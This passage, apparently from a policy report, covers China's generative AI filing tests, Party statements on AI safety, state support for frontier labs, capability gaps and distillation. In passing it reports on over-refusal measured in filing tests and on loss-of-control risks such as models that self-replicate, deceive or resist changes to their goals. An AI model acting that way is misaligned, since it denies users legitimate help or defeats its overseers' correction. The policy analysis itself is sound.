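| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 916 acceptable (91.6%), pass |
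| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 907 acceptable (90.7%), pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%), pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%), fail |

Lantern passes five of the six tests, but the output assessment requires it to pass them all. It fails because it refused 18 of the 300 legitimate questions, and the 5 percent limit allows only 15. The engineers adjust it to refuse less often and test again. It now refuses only 12 legitimate questions (4 percent), but it also refuses only 283 of the 300 forbidden ones (94.3 percent). It needed to refuse 285, so it fails again.

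Chance also affects the result with samples this small. A model that refuses 4 percent of legitimate questions has roughly a 15 percent chance of refusing more than 15 in a random sample of 300. The pass mark for answers, however, is generous. It applies to the model's output before any filtering, and a model can pass with one unacceptable answer in ten.

Once Lantern passes, the company submits its papers to the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office. Officials review them and question the model through a test account, then send the application to the CAC in Beijing. The CAC works with other ministries on the central review and issues a filing number, which the company must display. After an important update, the standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment, which is much quicker than a full review by officials.

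A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local cyberspace office and does not need its own central filing.

### How many services pass, and how long they wait

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had filed 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 apps built on filed models (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 services and 435 apps (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

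The CAC filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month, compared with 446 in all of 2025, or 37 a month. The pace also rose during 2026, from 48 filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October.

These numbers cover only successful filings. The CAC's notice omits refusals, withdrawn applications and waiting times, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it. If applications rose faster than successful filings, waits could grow longer even as filings increased.

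Apple launched its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in October 2024. They completed filing in China in July 2026, along with six other on-phone services, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice from the account of Beijing's cyberspace office. Versions for tablets and laptops followed in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The 21 months between the US launch and the July filing are weak evidence of how long the review itself takes, because they may include time Apple spent finding Chinese partners and dealing with trade disputes.

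### What the filing rules leave out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The national standard similarly defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public". A model that a bank uses only for its own staff therefore needs no filing, and neither does a chatbot sold only abroad.

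It is less clear how the standard applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, "etc." A laboratory that runs its own public chatbot clearly qualifies, but one that only posts its model's files online may not.

The exemption also covers internal research, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it to design the next one without filing. The feared "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI and capability grows rapidly, could therefore take place before any public release. Research ethics measures from 2023 still require outside experts to re-examine the ethics review of some projects, including opinion-shaping algorithms and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people. But a committee at the institution itself conducts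 the first review, and the measures do not limit the scale of training.

A PLA command tool falls outside the Interim Measures because the public cannot use it, though no article exempts the armed forces by name. The Cybersecurity Law explicitly leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission. The CAC therefore has no evident power to test a military model or delay its use.

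In China, the duty to file depends on a service's potential influence on public opinion. The rules contain no threshold based on computing power or dangerous capability, so a small chatbot must file while a much larger model kept inside a laboratory need not. The European Union, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

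The standard's list of 31 risks does not include a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown. A tester could still mark instructions for making a pathogen under a listed risk, such as danger to national security or to other people's health. But that would be only one bad answer out of 1,000, and the model could give 99 more and still pass.

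The CAC may yet fill part of this gap. In July 2026 it opened a second round of comment on a revision of China's general rules for internet services. Yicai reports that the revision adds a section on AI services, which would strengthen the response to "larger" AI safety risks, but Yicai's summary does not define "larger". The draft's opening articles make the state security organs responsible for fighting crimes that use the internet to endanger national security. The telecommunications regulator is responsible for approving services, which is consistent with Sheehan's finding that the MSS has no role in licensing models.

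### How regulators have adjusted the rules for industry

The clearest loosening came in 2023. The CAC's April draft of the Interim Measures required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content. Companies and scholars objected. The final text, published in July, instead called for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and added the exemption for work not offered to the public.

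Local registration has also helped companies that use AI rather than build it. In September and October 2026, 224 apps registered locally, far more than completed a central filing. A small company can add a chatbot to its product this way without assembling thousands of test questions, which supports the state's drive to spread AI through the economy.

Requirements have tightened too. The final standard is much more detailed than the draft of May 2024, for example on getting permission before using personal information or copyrighted work as training data. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly. Some of the new requirements are optional, so a company can pass even if its rules for labelling safety data do not cover all 31 risks.

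The MIIT notice on devices subjects manufacturers to new tests and expert reviews. But MIIT says the notice aims to create an "inclusive and prudent" environment, and one ministry official expected it to encourage people to buy more devices.

Local governments have a further reason to keep applications moving. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the capital's share of filed models, 30 percent in January, as an industrial achievement. Beijing had 325 filed services by late October, according to Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), which also gave a phone number for applicants who wanted advice. Officials who measure success by filings are unlikely to want many refusals.

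### Is filing mainly political censorship?

Critics can point to the duty to file, which depends on influence over public opinion, and to the standard's extra demands on core socialist values. The standard requires an applicant to block at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under that heading and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. It sets no keyword minimum for the other 14 risks. Tests of whether a model refuses forbidden questions need to cover only core socialist values and discrimination.

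The eight risks include pornography, terrorism and false information, as well as political ones such as subversion and harm to the national image. The other headings cover discrimination, copyright, trade secrets, privacy, defamation and unreliable advice. An applicant could meet the minimum for each risk with 1,130 questions: 400 on core socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The standard also requires limits on children's use and checks for backdoors in the model.

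Political control is therefore the strongest single purpose of filing, but calling filing "mainly censorship" understates how much ordinary consumer protection companies have to provide. Both the political and the consumer protection requirements almost entirely omit catastrophic risk, and that omission matters more for a coordinated slowdown than the balance between them.

### Does filing prove that Beijing can slow its developers?

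The licensing system shows that the state can delay a public release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can withhold a filing number, and even Apple had to wait for one. The CAC also knows which companies run public models and receives details of the computing resources behind them, and its provincial offices have experience with testing. If the government decided to restrain frontier AI, it could build on this system more quickly than it could start from nothing.

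There is little sign that Beijing has used filing to slow AI development since 2023. Filings have accelerated, and Chinese companies have kept releasing larger models. A developer whose release is delayed loses revenue and user feedback, which may slow its next model, but it can keep training in the meantime. The expensive training run is over by the time the CAC receives an application. To stop a training run, regulators would need a rule that applied during development, and none of China's binding AI rules yet does.

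## What the Party leadership said about AI safety, 2023 to 2025

While the CAC was writing tests for political content, China's leaders began to speak about dangers those tests don't cover. Xi called for human control over AI in October 2023, and in July 2024 the Central Committee promised "oversight systems" for AI safety in a major policy document. Foreign researchers disagree about what the leaders meant, and few of the statements led to duties for developers, new spending or an agency with enforcement power.

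### Promises abroad in 2023 and 2024

The demand that AI always remain under human control began with government advisers. An expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology included it in ethical norms published in September 2021. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for international rules, repeated the demand two years later, giving it the top leadership's backing. Chinese leaders had long promised "controllable" AI, but Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thinks they mostly meant China's control over the technology rather than people's control over a machine's behaviour.

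A few weeks after the initiative, Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI, along with the United States, the European Union and others. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, treats the signature as a sign of growing international convergence. Sheehan is more cautious. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had often complained that other countries might shut them out of rule-making, so China had good reason to sign whether or not it shared Britain's fears about frontier AI.

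Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The director of the US AI Safety Institute took part, so Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) infers that the talks may have covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. In August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The dialogue's one concrete result was a pledge in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and none of this diplomacy created new duties for Chinese AI developers.

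### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

Roughly every five years, the Central Committee holds a "third plenum" to set economic and social policy. The 2024 meeting adopted a 50-page decision with 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, as ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* explains. One measure was to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version (建立人工智能安全监管制度).

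Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." *Jianguan* is the usual Chinese term for what a regulator does, so the original suggests somewhat more active control than "oversight". The Party's translators also rendered *anquan* as "safety", although they had used "security" in some earlier documents. That choice mostly shows how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause, though Concordia AI considers it significant.

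The official translation of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) mentions AI in four of its 60 numbered items.

| Item | Subject | What the Central Committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Productivity and new industries | Better policies and governance for strategic industries, including AI |
| 28 | The Belt and Road, China's overseas development programme | International platforms for cooperation on AI and other subjects |
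| 40 | Management of the internet | Better mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI |
| 51 | Public security | Oversight systems for AI safety |

Item 51 starts with emergency command and disaster relief, moves on to workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological risks, and ends with a sentence about cybersecurity and AI. Sheehan concludes that Xi and his colleagues had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He rules out political content as the subject because item 40 deals with generative AI separately.

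His argument about content is strong, but item 51's placement gives much less evidence about which physical or technical dangers the leaders feared. The same sentence also covers cybersecurity, so the clause could refer to hacked models and leaked data as easily as to a system that escapes human control. A reader in 2024 could reasonably conclude that the leaders saw AI as a possible source of large accidents, but not that they expected machines to take over.

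The Party's study guide for officials was more explicit than the decision. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reports that Xi is said to have edited the guide himself. It told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". It also said that people must always be able to control AI, because AI would determine "the fate of all mankind", and that regulators should act before harm occurs. These passages are much closer than the decision to the language of Western scientists who fear catastrophe.

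Other official guidance had a different emphasis. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not loss of control. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* then called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The answer on productivity in Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a guide compiled by publishers under the Party's propaganda and personnel departments, lists AI among the technologies driving industrial change. Its warning to local officials against rushing into new industries and creating bubbles concerns wasted investment rather than AI safety.

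The plenum did not settle who would supervise AI safety or how. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) records that Party leaders in the national legislature met the day after the plenum and promised to carry out the tasks it had assigned them. The AI law had already stalled. The Economist attributes this to a dispute in which the industry ministry asked researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development.

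According to The Economist, most of China's security officials also wanted speed, because they saw falling behind the United States as the bigger risk. The magazine names none of them, so the claim is weak evidence on its own, but it is one of the few direct reports from this period of what the security apparatus wanted.

### A turn toward catastrophic risk, or more of the same?

Sheehan begins his case for a real change with scientists. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the risk of an intelligence explosion. He and his co-authors wrote that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". When Sheehan wrote, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

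Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, was giving similar warnings more often. In 2023 he joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in writing a paper that named human extinction as a possible outcome of AI. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work on AI. Academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies and, in Sheehan's view, often have more influence over policy than their American counterparts. Their fears could therefore plausibly reach the leadership.

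According to Concordia AI, Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. A state research funder had also begun offering grants for work on aligning AI with human values.

But the scientists did not all agree. Gao told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that human-level AI was a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently toward safety. Sheehan himself called the plenum documents a "mixed picture".

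The opposing interpretation is that Beijing was continuing two older policies, controlling information and supporting industry. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing tightens ideological control when it feels technologically strong and favours growth when it feels weak. In 2021, when the economy grew 8.4 percent and Chinese companies led in facial recognition, the state cracked down on technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared and growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI.

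Sheehan contributed to both works, which shows that the two interpretations can overlap. Officials may worry about catastrophe and still time regulation according to economic conditions.

The best evidence for continuity is an August 2024 interview with Xinhua in which Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, discussed how the plenum decision would affect cyberspace. He promised stronger domestic models, more computing power, and standards for safety testing and emergency response. But the misuse he wanted to prevent was leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. The CAC was the agency best placed to supervise AI models, and Zhuang's summary would have fitted its existing filing rules.

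Safety work can also become part of industrial policy. Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards for evaluating models and making them safe. A safety standard in such a system may protect people, but it may equally help Chinese companies sell their products or let the government direct the market.

The history of tightening and loosening does not fully explain the plenum's safety clause. The Central Committee added it when China's leaders felt they were behind the United States, and under the earlier pattern they would have loosened control. They may have had a new concern that did not depend on how confident they felt. Or the clause may have been easy to accept because it imposed nothing immediately.

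Later events could help show which of these explanations is right. Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, especially in unreleased models, would point to fear of catastrophe. Sheehan suggested watching for a state institution with the authority to test frontier systems, and for regulation that uses laboratories' safety evaluations. If the continuity explanation is right, new rules would mostly concern content, data and product quality.

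If regulators adopt a safety rule when China is ahead and abandon it when a foreign laboratory pulls away, that would support Singer and Sheehan's account. Keeping a rule even though it makes Chinese laboratories fall further behind would be strong evidence that regulators acted out of fear.

### The safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025

China Media Project (2024) noted that the plenum decision contained few specifics. TC260, the CAC's standards committee, provided some specifics when it released its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework separates risks that arise inside an AI system, such as flawed models or data, from risks that arise when people use it. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 initiative. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025.

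Version 1.0 of the framework raised the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable in the future, as one item in a long list. In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Sheehan, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, reads this change as a sign of growing concern.

The 2024 text already covered biological misuse, warning that AI would help people without expert training obtain dangerous weapons. Version 2.0, from 2025, explained in more detail how a model trained on broad scientific material and combined with search tools could give extremists knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

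The change on open models matters more for Chinese industry, because many of its leading companies release them. In 2024 the drafters mainly warned that a defect in a shared base model could spread to products built on it. Sheehan found that by 2025 they were also concerned about deliberate abuse. Abuse is harder for developers to deal with, because they can correct a defect in the next release but cannot recall copies that criminals have already downloaded.

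Version 1.0 listed these frontier risks, but Concordia AI found that TC260's technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at them. The measures did include research on making models explainable, and ways to track and share information about safety incidents.

Neither version is binding or gives a regulator power to stop a model. But TC260's guidance can become part of regulation. Its February 2024 technical document on generative AI led to the national standard for model filing. The document mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication, but the standard leaves them out. The omission shows that a frontier risk can appear in Chinese guidance for more than a year without companies having to test for it. It is not evidence that regulators rejected the new framework, because the drafters had finished the standard before version 2.0 came out.

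In January 2025 TC260 published a draft list of possible future standards, including some on loss of control and the use of AI in cyber-attacks.

### Xi's Politburo session of April 2025

Xi addressed the Politburo on AI on 25 April 2025, after a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official account of his speech was mostly about development. Xi admitted weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies and told officials to face the gap and work harder. In CSET's translation, he wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI", which would require breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software.

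Near the end, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for a system of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

ChinaTalk judged Xi's remarks on safety more forward-looking than those at the 2018 session, and possibly more so than anything he had said on the subject before. It also noted that they resembled papers on "early warning thresholds" that China's new AI safety association had circulated in Paris that February. The similarity may mean that safety researchers had reached Xi's speechwriters, but it does not establish it, because the Third Plenum had already used almost the same vocabulary for biological risks, and officials apply it to many kinds of emergency.

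Xi could want early warnings about dangerous systems and still want Chinese laboratories to build such systems first. A contributor to DigiChina's forum thought Xi was more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in racing toward general intelligence. Even if that is right, nothing in the speech suggested that laboratories should train models more slowly.

MIIT was acting on the development goals by early June, but the legal response on safety took until October. That month, a spokesman for the legislature announced an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law to strengthen the monitoring and regulation of AI risks, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). The amendment added no licensing requirement, and the account of Xi's speech mentioned no budget or agency for the warning system.

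### China's AI safety network

Britain and the United States created government institutes in 2023 to test frontier models. China instead started in its two largest cities. In July 2024 Shanghai set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance with the Shanghai AI Lab and a local testing centre. In September Beijing set up an institute led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has long warned about advanced AI. At the start of 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of activity by the Shanghai laboratory since its launch.

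The national counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research institutions that appeared in Paris in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit. Prominent experts were the driving force behind it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its launch a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but say the association faces substantial obstacles at home.

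The association gave foreign safety institutes a Chinese group to talk to. The government also showed more interest in international AI meetings. It sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit as Xi's special representative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, and China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not.

At home, however, the association cannot order a company to submit a model or stop training one. Its members can test models and advise ministries, and some did so before it existed. Concordia AI had counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. If Beijing later required such tests, regulators could draw on this expertise.

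Political support for AI safety remained uneven. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AI should always be under human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But official accounts of the main sessions at the World Internet Conference that November barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concludes that experts, not top leaders, were still driving discussion of frontier risk there.

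### What Chinese companies promised

By mid-2024, the heads of several Chinese AI companies were speaking about extreme risks. At a conference in June, Baichuan's chief executive compared advanced AI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility that a model could have its own intentions. In May, another developer, Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside American and European companies at a summit in Seoul.

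The domestic pledge of December 2024 covered far more of the industry, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. Signatories promised to take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects and to advance research on frontier safety, including the safety of AI agents and robots. The AI Industry Alliance, which organised the pledge, also develops safety tests with CAICT, a think tank under MIIT. Most of those tests concern content, data and ethics, though one includes questions about hostility to humanity and dangerous chemicals.

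The companies set no deadline for carrying out the domestic pledge. The Seoul commitments had a deadline of the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign them in May 2024. Safety research by companies was growing from a low base. Concordia AI identified five private laboratories with a sustained record of frontier safety papers at the end of 2024, up from two in May.

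The pledge may have encouraged some of this work, and it gives MIIT and CAICT a way to ask companies what they are doing. But it contains no budget for safety research and no penalty for breaking a promise. If a signatory trained a dangerous model without testing it, the pledge would not require the company to report this or a regulator to intervene.

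## Whether the Chinese state is racing to build the most advanced AI, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek, a small laboratory in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1 a few weeks after signing the December 2024 safety pledge. R1 came close to the best American systems, and anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion, as Gul recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026).

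DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting on 20 January 2025, the day of the release, where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on his annual work report, so officials had evidently noticed him before investors did. Four weeks later Xi invited him to a symposium with the heads of China's leading private companies. The invitations show that the leadership wanted companies like his to succeed, but they are weak evidence that it shared his aim of building artificial general intelligence.

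### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The government's main AI policy of 2025 was about using AI. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

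A phone with a preinstalled assistant would presumably count towards these targets whether its model is the best in the world or a year old. A later plan for factories has the same emphasis. In CSET's translation, officials promise the "deep application" of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing, along with specialised models for every industrial sector.

Part of AI Plus also helps frontier developers. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) describes eight kinds of support, including stronger basic models, computing power, data and talent, behind the six fields. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the State Council gave state capital a role and encouraged patient private investors.

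In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The committee called for breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies, but the "commanding heights" it told officials to seize were in AI's industrial applications. It reserved "extraordinary measures" for a list of technologies that included chips and basic software but not AI models. If China's leaders had expected the first superintelligent system to decide the contest with the United States, they would probably have written these passages differently.

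### Money, chips and electricity

DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in its second funding round, in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The technology site Zhidx, summarising that report, gives the sum as 105.5 billion yuan and says state-owned investors supplied about 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in the first round.

State-owned investors contributed about 28.5 billion yuan. The national AI development fund put in only 1 billion, the same as in the first round. Most of the rest came from state-owned businesses such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, which invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. Registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) confirm that the two telecom companies took part. They may have invested because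 officials asked them to, or because they expected a profit. The largest investors, Tencent and the battery maker CATL together with its chairman, were private.

These are small sums by American standards. Amazon alone told investors in February 2026 to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, more than twelve times DeepSeek's round. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and DeepSeek must also pay its staff, but these details don't explain so large a difference. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

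The Chinese state spends more heavily on the infrastructure that models depend on. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan in registered capital. A separate programme steers data centres towards western provinces, where land and power are cheap. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li (2026) reports a common industry view that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on computing power. That would benefit China, which has plenty of electricity.

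Chinese laboratories still had trouble getting chips in late 2026. DeepSeek doubled the size of its funding round midway through, partly because Nvidia's high-end processors kept getting more expensive and partly to protect itself if the AI boom collapsed. The memory maker CXMT and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC bought shares in DeepSeek, which may help DeepSeek obtain domestic hardware later. American export controls also affected release dates. Zhipu, a Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, was expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but EconoTimes reported that limits on advanced computing could delay it until 2027.

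### The case that Beijing mainly wants adoption

The published targets are the most direct evidence for this view, but Beijing's chip policy may be stronger evidence, because it meant giving up advanced chips. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed sales, whereas a government racing to build superintelligence would have bought every one it could get.

China has also not gathered its scarce computing power in one place. Gul counts three leading American developers against a changing group of dozens in China. Competition among so many companies lowers prices and spreads AI quickly, which suits AI Plus. But it is wasteful for a single enormous training run, because each company needs its own processors, engineers and data.

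There are other explanations. Chinese leaders may want artificial general intelligence and believe that competition and Chinese-made chips are the surest way to get it. They may also be keeping a more ambitious programme secret, although one that rivalled the American laboratories would be hard to hide because of the chips and electricity it would need. Adoption can also help frontier development, because paying customers finance the next model.

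### The case that it backs the frontier too

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should "win superiority" in AI, without limiting this goal to applications. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030. State-owned companies then bought into DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

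Other Chinese developers speak in similar terms. At the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, citing Anthropic's Claude, which had written most of the code for its own programming tool. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, argued that fear of the risks was no reason to give up on general intelligence. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, who also wants to build general intelligence, warned that China might be falling further behind the United States.

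By the end of the year, DeepSeek was also treating self-improvement as a danger. On 3 December it published a summary of its internal policy on systemic risk, covering cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the company's definition of loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, resist changes to their goals, or create and improve other AI systems without human direction.

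Under its policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with other companies' models. Its staff test the model in each of the four areas without the filters used on the company's own website, because people who download the weights will not have those filters. The result places the model in one of three tiers, which 刘 (2026) describes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

- **L1:** The model is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the relevant safety assessment.
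- **L2:** It equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed systems. Publication requires further risk analysis, safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** It equals or beats the leading closed systems. The committee may approve publication only if the assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

The threshold therefore rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. A model too dangerous to publish one year could be classed as L1 the next without becoming any safer. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and products, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. However, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model independently, as 程 (2026) notes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

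The tiers govern release and do not make DeepSeek train more slowly. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had said it paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. No major Chinese laboratory has announced a similar pause.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants strong Chinese models and helps pay for them, but its deadlines and largest programmes concern chips and AI adoption. The ambition to build artificial general intelligence comes mostly from the companies.

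### How far Chinese models trail

By two measures, Chinese models were three to four months behind American ones in late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 23 October, matched a closed American model released 93 days earlier on the Progress Index, which tracks capability across successive releases, according to EconoTimes. A Mozilla report gives a lag of four months for Chinese open-weight models in general, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

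Both can measure a lag only for a level that the follower has already reached. If American laboratories speed up, the lag behind their newest model will be longer than the last one measured, and nobody will know its length until a Chinese model catches up. Public indexes also omit unreleased models, so the lag between the best models inside the laboratories could be longer or shorter than four months.

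Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and blames export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The possible delay to GLM-5.5 is consistent with this forecast.

Estimates of how far China trails the US vary much more when measured by performance than by time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in October. But on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points (roughly 20 percent) below the leading closed models. These percentages depend on which tests an index includes and how hard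 they are. On an easy test, every good model scores near the top, so the gap almost disappears.

The differences are also larger in some skills than in others. The British and American government testing institutes examined an earlier model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In one of the tests, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

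Zhou, by contrast, cites a score of 84.5 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, and says the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two results concern different models and tasks, so both may be right. For a government worried about hacking, the gap in building working attacks probably matters more than a gap of three or four months on a general index.

### What distillation contributes

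Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, often in programming or mathematics, and records the answers, including the reasoning if the model displays it. The developer then removes the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. This costs far less than discovering the same skills through experiments, and laboratories everywhere do it with their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing systems.

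In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

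The second view seems more plausible. Distillation cannot supply the engineering that lets Chinese laboratories train models of more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on limited hardware. The laboratories have published much of that engineering. But distillation helps explain why they follow so closely without taking a clear lead. A laboratory can't copy a model until it can query that model, so one that relied on distillation alone would always be some months behind.

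Distillation may also explain part of the difference in cyber skills. American companies train their models to refuse many requests for working attacks, so Chinese developers have fewer such answers to copy. If American laboratories stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil once they had caught up. A pause in the United States would therefore slow them somewhat, though they could keep using their own methods.

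### Models as a strategic asset

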